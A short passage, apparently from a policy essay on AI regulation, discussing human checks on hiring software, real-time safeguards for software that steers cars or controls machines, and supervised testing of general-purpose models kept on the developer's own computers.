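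A regulator can require a qualified person to check how software ranks job applicants before anyone acts on the result, much as the FCA did with automated financial advice. A hiring decision can wait a day for that check, but software that steers a car or controls a machine needs a safeguard that acts as fast as it does. A developer could also test a powerful general-purpose model with a few vetted users under a regulator's supervision, but only while it keeps the model on its own computers, because it can't recall copies once they are published.
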